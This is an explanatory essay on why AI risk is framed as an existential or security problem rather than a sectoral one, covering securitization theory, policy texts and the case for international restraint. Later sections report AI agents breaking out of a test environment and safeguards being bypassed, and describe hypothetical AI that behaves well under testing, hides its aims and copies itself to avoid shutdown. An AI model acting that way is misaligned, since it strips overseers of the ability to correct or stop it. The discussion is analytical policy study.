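# Why AI safety is often framed as an existential or security problem rather than a sectoral one

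## What existential, security and sectoral mean when applied to AI risk

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People in the field disagree about what kind of problem AI is, and so about which part of government should deal with it. Some believe that advanced AI could endanger whole nations or the human species, and want governments to control it roughly as they control nuclear weapons. Others see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose harms arise from particular uses. They would leave those harms to the agencies that already regulate medicine, finance and transport.

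A hospital's AI tool misreading a scan, so that a patient's cancer goes untreated, is an example of a sectoral risk. The tool is a medical product, and most rich countries have a regulator for those. In the United States it is the Food and Drug Administration, which the health-technology outlet DHInsights lists among the existing agencies that would oversee AI under the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

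In the other case, somebody uses a general-purpose AI model to plan an attack on a power grid. The energy regulator can order grid operators to tighten their defences, but the company that built the model is not an energy company. Police can pursue the attacker if the attacker is within reach. Responsibility for the model could plausibly fall to the energy regulator, an intelligence agency, a new AI regulator or an international body. The choice depends a good deal on how people classify the danger.

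### Existential and catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have introduced "existential risk" in its present sense in 2002. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an online essay, quotes his definition as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord defined it as a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Both definitions cover more than extinction. The US Congress chose a narrower meaning in 2022, and the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction.

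The narrow definition is simpler, but it leaves out cases that worry specialists just as much. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists several, including a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves survivors at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning, and an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Some philosophers doubt that extinction would be so terrible in itself, because they give little weight to people who would never be born, but Greaves points out that even they would probably count a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. The broad definition is harder to apply, because nobody living just after such a takeover could be certain that it was permanent. Whether an existential catastrophe has happened may therefore stay a matter of probability for a very long time.

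A catastrophic risk is less severe than an existential one, involving harm on the scale of mass death or national breakdown from which humanity could still recover. Lawmakers set the threshold at very different levels. Congress reserved "global catastrophic risk" for events that would seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. California's 2025 law on AI developers, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a much lower threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

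The incident must also involve an AI model in one of three ways. The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Under that wording, an attack on the power grid would qualify if a model ran it by itself, but apparently not if a model coached a human attacker, however large the blackout.

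A threat can be catastrophic or existential without being a security problem. Congress's examples of such threats include asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, which involve no enemy. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them, might not involve one either, at least not a human one. Most security problems are also far from existential. A spy who steals a chip design, for example, creates work for the security services but does not threaten the country's survival. The political scientist Steve Saideman has complained that politicians stretch the term "existential threat" until it means nothing. He gave the example of climate change, which he said may be existential for the Maldives but not for the United States or Canada.

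### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of what political scientists call the Copenhagen School, set out an influential theory of securitization in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In this theory, an issue becomes a security issue through what people say about it and what others then let them do. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they sorted issues by their place in public life. Some issues are outside politics. Others are political, which means that governments spend money on them, legislators argue about them, and the usual rules apply. Securitization is the further step that takes an issue beyond those rules.

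The process begins when an actor, usually somebody with authority such as a minister, declares that something faces a threat to its survival. The thing under threat, called the referent object, is traditionally the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or an animal species, provided that people grant it a legitimate claim to survive. Theorists call the declaration a securitizing move, and it succeeds only if an audience accepts it. That audience may be the public, or only the political and military elites whose consent matters. Acceptance gives the actor licence to take exceptional measures that normal procedure would forbid, such as secrecy, mass surveillance, the suspension of rights or war.

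Suppose a national security adviser tells legislators that a hostile state could use AI models to black out the country. The adviser is the actor, the blackout is the threat, the adviser's own state is the referent object and the legislators are the audience. The move succeeds if the legislators respond by letting the president block the release of any AI model without giving reasons, and fails if they only ask the energy regulator to update its standards, because the grid then remains an ordinary political issue.

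Securitizing an issue does not settle whether the threat is real. Road accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments securitized terrorism after September 2001. Wæver located the "securityness" of an issue in the community that handles it, calling it "a quality, not of threats but of their handling" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*). *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), which applies the theory to American texts about AI, also states that a successful securitization shows only that the portrayal of danger persuaded people. So neither the description of AI as "securitized" nor a president's alarm about it is evidence either way about whether its dangers are real.

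The theory's founders distrusted emergency politics and generally wanted issues moved back into ordinary debate. Some critics reply that certain dangers deserve emergency treatment. They usually cite climate change, which they think will get enough resources only if it is treated as an emergency. Much of the argument over AI repeats this disagreement.

Scholars also dispute how exceptional a measure must be. The Copenhagen School had in mind leaders who break free of the rules, but Floyd notes that others have objected that liberal democracies do not always respond to threats that way. American handling of AI in 2026 is hard to place on this scale. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reported that in June the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards.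 Export licensing is an old and lawful tool, but its use on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is much less familiar.

Secrecy is closer to what the theorists had in mind. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models, but it had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) observed that, as of mid-October, outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered. Voluntary testing is a mild measure, but the public cannot debate a framework it has not seen.

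### Threats, risks and normal politics

There is a good deal of middle ground between emergency powers and everyday politics. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry (2012) distinguished threat-based security, which deals with direct causes of harm such as an enemy with a weapon, from risk-based security, which deals with the conditions that make harm possible and leads to long-term precaution. Corry held that the politics of risk was not securitization, but later writers mostly treat it as a milder form. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use a three-way scheme, adapted from other scholars, that places threat-based and risk-based security alongside normal politics.

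| | Threat-based security | Risk-based security | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people describe the issue | A direct danger to the survival of something they value | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something that government can measure and adjust |
| What they try to do | Defend against an outside threat | Improve governance and build resilience | Get the most benefit, weighed against other goods |
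| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs |

Morsut and Rhinard (2025), in *The collective securitisation of climate change*, distinguish threat from risk by the language used, who gains authority, and the policy tools. Treating an issue as a threat involves dramatic calls for immediate action and gives authority to high-level, often military, bodies. Treating it as a risk involves talk of vulnerabilities that need monitoring, gives authority to technical experts, and tends to rely on models, guidelines and assessment matrices.

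The 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress, is threat-based because it presents AI as a contest with a hostile rival, chiefly China. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is mainly risk-based. It required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and the results of safety tests, so that officials could spot trouble early. The question of who pays for the electricity that data centres use belongs to normal politics, because it involves bargaining between interests rather than a threat to survival. In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to shield households from higher bills while speeding up permits for AI companies that want to generate their own power.

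These categories overlap. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells remark that reporting duties like those in the Biden order are standard practice in the drug and aviation industries, where they are justified without appealing to security. A government can also use more than one framing in the same document. A few lines after discussing electricity bills, the White House asks for national security agencies with enough technical skill to understand what the most capable models can do.

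### Protecting a state and protecting humanity

Calling AI a security problem leaves open whose security is at stake. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) proposed the term macrosecuritization for cases where the referent object, the thing to be protected, is larger than a state, usually humanity. The Copenhagen School had previously concentrated on states and similar groups because such groups easily cast one another as threats, and because a speaker who appeals on behalf of everyone has trouble finding an audience. Buzan and Wæver examined whether the school had underrated securitization on the larger scale.

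Both referent objects appear in writing about AI. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, issued a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction. In a widely read 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner saw China as a danger to the "free world" led by the United States.

Protecting one country and protecting humanity can call for opposite policies. A government pursuing the first goal may try to build the strongest AI before its rivals do, while one pursuing the second may seek an agreement with those rivals that nobody builds it yet. Sometimes one policy serves both goals. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that if the US government forced AI companies to guard their model weights against Chinese theft, terrorists would also find it harder to get them.

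### Rules for a field and rules for a model

Regulators other than security agencies can also oversee AI. Sector-specific rules are rules for AI that the regulators of medicine, banking, aviation and other sectors make and enforce, each in its own field. The White House framework recommends this approach for most uses of AI. Under its proposals, Congress would create no new federal rulemaking body and would rely on existing regulators "with subject matter expertise" and on industry-led standards. The medical regulator would then oversee a hospital's scan-reading tool, because it understands the consequences of a missed tumour and can compare the tool with other ways of reading a scan.

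Cross-sector rules, which lawyers often call horizontal, apply to an AI model or its developer whether the model is used in medicine, banking or any other field. California's law, for example, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It also gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts from three jurisdictions and associates the horizontal approach with the European Union and the sectoral one with the United States, though California's law shows that the United States has horizontal rules too.

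Cross-sector rules make sense only if the sectors share something that the rules can govern, and they have done so since large general-purpose models arrived. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in European Commission guidance, defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and that other companies can build into many different products. *Recital 99* of the Act gives large generative models as the typical example because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video. A developer trains such a model once, on a very broad collection of data. A hospital can then feed it clinical notes, a bank can feed it loan applications, and an attacker can ask it about the control systems of a power station. The scan tool might itself be a thin layer of software over the same model, in which case a flaw in the model could appear in the clinic and the bank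 in the same week.

Frontier models are the most capable of these general-purpose models at a given time. Because "most capable" is hard to define in a statute, legislators have instead used compute, the processing power that goes into a model. The Californian text that AGORA archives defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later rounds of training. A fixed number is easy to check but goes out of date quickly, so the legislature told the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year.

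A rule that applies across sectors need not be a security measure. California's developers send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, a civilian agency, and the law provides for public reports based on them. A defence ministry could impose much the same duties and keep everything secret. The choice of who runs the system is therefore separate from the choice of what the rules apply to, and the main positions on AI differ on both.

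Advocates of global security argue that advanced AI endangers all humanity and states must restrain it together. Advocates of national security argue that AI will shape the balance of power, so each government should guard the technology and use it as a strategic asset. Defenders of sector-specific rules want the regulators of medicine, finance, transport and other fields to police the uses of AI, mostly under laws they already enforce. Supporters of cross-sector rules want a civilian regulator with authority over the most capable models and the companies that build them, however the models are used.

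## Who describes AI as a security problem, and why

The fear that thinking machines might endanger humanity began with a few mathematicians and philosophers, long before anybody built a frontier model. They had no AI products to sell. Scientists, company heads and governments took up the fear later, and often meant something different by it.

### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

The British statistician I. J. Good broke German codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. In a 1965 paper, he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would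 be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, later writers often leave out that proviso, and also the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claimed that human survival depended on building the machine early. Barrat thinks that Good, writing during the Cold War, hoped the machine would rescue people from dangers such as the nuclear arms race. By 1998 Good had changed his mind. In a biographical note for an award, he wrote that "survival" should probably read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

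In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge complained that I. J. Good, who had described an ultraintelligent machine, did not pursue the idea's "most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) turned a frightening idea into a security policy. It listed ways in which intelligent life might come to a sudden end, roughly in order of probability. The first four were deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in, and "badly programmed superintelligence". As an example of bad programming, Bostrom described a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

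Bostrom took the atomic bomb as his model, counting its first test as the first man-made existential risk because there was some concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He argued that people have learned to handle most dangers by trial and error, but that this cannot work for extinction because no one would survive to learn from it. National laws would not be enough either, since a less scrupulous country could still develop a dangerous technology. He therefore wanted governments to shift from seeking security through national strength towards an international system that could prevent arms races. He defended pre-emptive force, as a last resort, against a country that refused to regulate a technology capable of destroying everyone.

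People who argue for treating AI like nuclear weapons now use these arguments, but Bostrom's worked example was nanotechnology. He wanted superintelligence to arrive early because it could help people deal with the other risks on his list.

### The 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, calling on the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a preamble, the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. They wanted to make this easier and to show how many experts shared those concerns.

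Fortune (2023) reported that the AI extinction statement had over 300 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. It also listed the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and AI professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign.

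The sentence contains no policy, and it compares AI to risks that different institutions handle. Health ministries deal with pandemics, while soldiers and diplomats deal with nuclear war, so people who wanted different institutions for AI could all sign it. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, compared the moment to the years before the atomic bomb, when physicists could already discuss what was coming. He called for as much effort as countries had put into reducing nuclear risks. The release also described addressing the harms AI was already causing as crucial.

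Five months later the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or a failure of control, and were particularly worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

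The governments mentioned housing, employment, health, bias and privacy, but not extinction, and they left each country free to classify risks in its own way. For frontier models, they promised research, safety testing and further meetings. In securitization theory, this is the language of risk, since nobody asked for emergency powers.

### Britain renames its institute

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. The institute's first function was to test advanced AI systems. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* gives the example of developing ways to analyse training data for bias.

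On 14 February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name would reflect the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications", including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

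Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he wrote in a statement published as the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had, and that other parts of his department dealt with bias. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said security had been its focus from the start. But eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reported a significant departure from the original mandate.

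eWeek seems to be right about bias, given the example from 2023. The ministers' claim of continuity is easier to believe for weapons and cyberattacks, because governments had singled out biotechnology and cybersecurity at Bletchley. Kyle also kept loss of control on the list, telling Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves". "Security" in the British sense now covers everything from fraud to uncontrollable AI, and most of the risks in that range are far from existential.

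The AI Now Institute, an American research group, disliked the change for another reason. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), it read the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards using frontier models in defence and intelligence, just as the big AI companies were moving into that business. Although it criticised the new name, the institute also made a security argument, warning that the models' vulnerability to hacking could threaten national security.

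### Two studies of the language

Two research teams have analysed collections of texts to try to find out who generally describes AI as a security problem. A few famous episodes are not enough evidence to establish this.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells gathered 25 American texts from government bodies, scientists and technical organisations, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation", "adversary" and "militarization", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" appeared 1,367 times and "risk" 1,135 times, compared with 383 for "threat" and 255 for "adversary".

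The clearest contrast is between the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which emphasized militarization over regulation, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which did the reverse. Militarization accounted for 10.67% of all codings in the report and 1.60% in the order, while regulation accounted for 3.34% and 20.32%. The report also referred to China 696 times.

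Most of the scientists and technical experts in the sample wanted to protect humanity as a whole, so their appeals count as macrosecuritization. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, scientists issued statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice about catastrophic risks to humanity and the need for states to act together. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class these statements as risk-based because the scientists wanted international governance and did not ask for extraordinary measures.

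Some writers class the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement as threat-based, citing the word "extinction", its urgency and its comparison with nuclear war. This seems debatable, because the signatories asked for priority, which governments also give to ordinary problems, and named no exceptional measure.

A sample of 25 texts cannot show how common the security framing is. The researchers chose government documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so a drug regulator's guidance on diagnostic software was unlikely to be included. Even so, two of the texts treated AI as normal politics, including a 2024 State Department statement that described no threat. Two news outlets are also weak evidence about the American press, and the study covers no other country. Counting codes can show how people talk about AI,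 but not whether audiences accept the security framing.

Guo and Zhang compared official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China, dating from 2023 to 2025. They used software to find which terms appeared together within a moving window of 15 words in each collection, and to score each pair from −1 to 1. A positive score means that the terms occur together more often than they would by chance. Guo and Zhang then built a network of these pairs for each jurisdiction and looked for the terms with the most influential connections, which they took as a sign of where governing happens.

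| | Terms most closely tied to "safety" | Most influential terms in the network |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | health (0.52), security (0.32) | conformity assessment, notified body, quality management |
| United States | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | education, employment, finance |
| China | stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) | generated content, labelling, content |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the United States and China use the same vocabulary for different things. European officials treat AI as a product that organisations called "notified bodies" must certify before it goes on sale. American officials treat it as a technical system that should work reliably in each sector. Chinese officials are concerned with how AI services affect social order. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it doesn't capture the distinction Britain made when it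 renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The researchers acknowledge that policy texts describe how governments intend to govern, which may differ from what they do. They also caution that they studied only three large powers over a short period. The small American collection is another weakness. It contains "finance" only six times and "safety" 26 times, compared with 154 times for "safety" in the European collection. A few sentences listing sectors, such as "education, employment, finance and health", could have pushed those words to the top of the American network.

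The United States appears mostly concerned with adversaries in one study and with reliability and employment in the other, most likely because the researchers selected different documents. National security texts contain much more about threats than general federal guidance on AI does.

### The harm that people fear

One explanation for the security framing is the danger itself. If AI could kill millions of people, or everyone, nuclear weapons are an obvious comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Writers in this field justify the comparison by pointing out that both technologies have peaceful and destructive uses, both could harm whole societies, and the competition over AI resembles the Cold War.

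Hatz found that nuclear models dominate in proposals about global catastrophe and international security, while the EU's AI Act borrows from product safety law. This difference would make sense if people framed AI according to the harm they feared, turning to arms control to prevent mass death and product rules to prevent faulty products. Hatz included only works that make the nuclear comparison, so the review cannot show how popular it is overall.

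Many critics find the comparison with nuclear weapons misleading. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect, and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the cases differ, partly because it makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. This may well be true, but it also gives some writers a reason to invoke nuclear weapons besides the similarity of the danger.

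The early history is better evidence that fear of the harm itself helps explain why people describe AI as a security problem. I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom described machines that could escape human control decades before today's AI industry existed. Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about existential risks, which suggests the topic was not a good way to win attention.

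The danger cannot be the whole explanation, though, because people have described similar dangers differently. The governments at Bletchley worried about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and responded with research and testing. Others have looked at much the same list and called for a race against China.

### The job of the speaker

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute much of the difference between government texts to the bodies that wrote them. A national security commission's job is to look for enemies, while a White House that has to direct civilian agencies looks for things those agencies can regulate. Researchers have found similar effects in policy on floods and climate change.

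The explanation is plausible, but the comparison between the commission's report and Biden's order is weak support for it. Different bodies produced the documents, in different years and under different administrations, and any of these differences could account for the gap. The researchers suggest that threat language was more common under President Trump and risk language under Biden, though they call the evidence inconclusive. One of Trump's orders, on the use of AI in federal agencies, leans towards risk language.

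How a document describes AI also depends on its subject. Militarization made up 43.7% of codings in a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, about four times the share in the commission's report. The service is a civilian body that briefs Congress on all kinds of topics, so the report probably focused on military matters because its subject was AI and national security.

Britain's institute is another awkward case. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which chose the security label even though it is not a security ministry. The institute's new partners in defence and policing may now strengthen that outlook, but they cannot have caused it originally.

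### Rivalry between states

American and Chinese leaders both describe AI as a contest that their country must not lose. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many examples. Announcing a 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. At the United Nations in 2023, the Chinese ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony.

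Abiri also sees signs of rivalry in China's rules. In 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, but kept strict content controls and still required security assessments. Abiri cautions that China makes policy behind closed doors, so outsiders have to infer its motives from speeches and changes between drafts.

Rivalry between countries is a good explanation for talk of protecting one's own nation, but it doesn't explain appeals on behalf of humanity well. Chinese professors and American executives signed the same statement about extinction, and both countries' governments joined the Bletchley Declaration. Rivalry can still add to fears for humanity, as it did for Good in 1998, when he expected competition between countries to prevent anyone from stopping.

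Guo and Zhang argue that competition over AI cannot explain why countries regulate it so differently, because governments are not regulating the same thing. That seems too strong, because American and Chinese officials can mean different things by "safety" and still compete for the same chips.

### The interests of those who speak

Some critics suspect that warnings of AI catastrophe serve the people who make them. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of the technology industry, think stories about an imminent machine takeover distract the public and regulators while a few companies gather economic and computing power with little resistance.

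There is solid evidence that companies cite national security when asking for favourable rules. Abiri examined their responses to the White House's 2025 request for comments on its AI plans. OpenAI warned that state laws could hold back the economy and undermine national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, partly on national security grounds. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, although it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly.

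The tactic predates the current AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

These examples, however, concern competition with China, not extinction. A company can use fear of losing a race to argue for removing rules, while fear of extinction is more naturally a reason to add them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes this point in a philosophical analysis of the distraction charge. It also questions whether technology executives owe their influence to talk of extinction, since their money and existing power would probably have given it to them anyway. Some people suspect that large companies welcome strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply, but that is a separate charge.

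Investors and nonprofits, like companies, have something to gain from describing AI as a security problem, though that doesn't make their claims false. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 essay cast AI as a struggle between the free world and China, founded an AI investment firm. The Center for AI Safety exists to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so its work depends on people taking those risks seriously. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded their study.

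### How the explanations fit together

A single speaker can have several of these motives at once. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned Congress of "extraordinarily grave threats to U.S. national security" within two or three years. He also argued that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. He may sincerely have feared both the technology and China, but his position also suited Anthropic, which wanted to keep building AI. Readers cannot tell from his testimony which motive mattered most.

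The explanations conflict only in their extreme versions. Companies cannot have invented the fear of superintelligence as a distraction, because Good and Bostrom had already written about it. The danger alone cannot explain the framing either, because people respond so differently to the same list of harms. It seems more likely that sincere fear of catastrophe produced the idea, and that institutions, rivalry and commercial interests then influenced who repeated it and what they asked for.

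In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In December 2024 he told a television interviewer that the United States had to lead in AI because its adversaries would use the technology.

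## The case for treating advanced AI as a threat to all of humanity

People who see advanced AI as a threat to everyone mostly share one argument but disagree about how likely the danger is. The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans at practically every intellectual task. It has five premises.

1. AI may come to exceed human abilities in general, including the ability to do AI research.
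2. Its makers cannot yet ensure that it does what they intend.
3. A failure at that level could be irreversible.
4. The harm would cross borders.
5. Competition punishes any company or country that slows down alone.

Advocates conclude that if all five are true, no sector regulator or single state could deal with the danger, so states must restrain the technology together.

### How the argument works

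The claim that AI may outgrow human abilities now depends mainly on the prospect of automated AI research, the loop that I. J. Good described in 1965. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems' capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. They admitted that it is hard to predict how much AI progress would accelerate.

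The worry about control comes from the way developers make these models. Programmers can search ordinary software for a faulty line, but an automated training process produces a large AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well. Researchers cannot reliably work out the model's aims from those numbers. They can test its behaviour, but a system might behave well in tests and differently once it had real power. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the letter as Xerxes wrote that nobody can yet test whether an AI will keep behaving well when it matters.

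Alignment is the task of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In the same post, reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. That estimate is a personal guess that nobody can check. The remark about the missing plan is better evidence, because it concerns Hubinger's own specialty and is unflattering to Anthropic.

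Advocates argue that a failure would be irreversible because a superintelligent system with the wrong aims would have a reason to avoid being switched off, by hiding those aims and copying itself to computers beyond people's reach. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, describes AIs that cover their tracks, replicate, make themselves smarter and eventually run automated factories. By then, people would have no way to correct the AIs.

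This premise has the least direct evidence, because nobody has seen such a failure. Weaker systems may fail first, in ways people can repair and learn from. Advocates reply that early warnings help only if someone can act on them quickly, so many want governments to prepare now.

The premise that the threat would cross borders is easier to accept. Software crosses borders in seconds, and there is no reason to expect a system that escaped human control to stay in one country. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, but pointed out that extinction would destroy both China and the United States, and that terrorists using AI could threaten both.

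Competition then discourages companies from slowing down. Suppose two companies believe that six months of extra safety work would make their next models much less dangerous. If both do the work, neither falls behind. If only one does, it loses customers and staff to the other, and the world still faces the danger from the other's model. Each may therefore skip the work, whatever it expects its rival to do, although both would prefer that both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to AI companies.

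The companies' conduct suggests that the pressure is strong but not absolute. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said a security breach in July had forced the company to pause its model training. According to ABC News, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei then announced slowdowns in September. But Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead, and a company worried about that is unlikely to wait for long.

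On this argument, sector regulators are not enough because they usually deal with AI when someone puts it to use. A medical regulator examines a diagnostic tool before hospitals buy it, but a dangerous model could do damage while its developer was still testing it, before it became a product. The July breach at OpenAI happened during testing, after the company's agents broke out of a locked test environment. A national AI regulator could inspect developers' laboratories, but only those in its own country. Even if the United States made every American company perfectly safe, a mistake in Beijing could still kill Americans, and China faces the same risk from American mistakes.

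Sector regulators could still handle misread scans and unfair loan decisions, which an international agency would be badly placed to judge.

### What the nuclear comparison supports

Nuclear weapons are a good precedent for several parts of the argument. A large nuclear war could kill far more people than any ordinary accident, and its fallout would reach countries that took no part. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other, yet they signed treaties limiting their arsenals because each feared what would happen without them. Rivals can therefore reach agreement, although the first attempt at international control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed.

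A misaligned AI could behave well for an inspector and badly afterwards, which a nuclear warhead cannot do because it has no aims. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed "Pacing the Frontier", compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The comparison works for speed, but it leaves out the possibility that an AI might try to outwit its engineers.

This difference also affects the remedy. Nuclear powers have relied heavily on deterrence, in which each side holds its fire because the other would retaliate. Deterrence works only if the owner of a weapon decides whether to use it, so it offers no protection against a system that its owner has lost control of. Someone who thinks misalignment is a fantasy could still accept the nuclear comparison for military uses of AI, but the case for taking misalignment seriously has to rest on other arguments.

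### Inspectors, chips, a treaty and a letter

Proposals for joint restraint differ mainly in how much they would stop. In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. The new agency could inspect any AI project above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how widely developers released them. Tracking compute and energy use could help it find these projects.

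The three wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave other issues, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. They also wanted smaller models exempted from heavy regulation. They opposed an outright halt to the development of superintelligence. They thought a halt would require something like global surveillance and might still fail.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed a club of countries in a 2024 article, "Chips for Peace". The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology under international safeguards. Members would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also work together, for example through export controls on chips and cloud computing, to stop non-members from undercutting those commitments.

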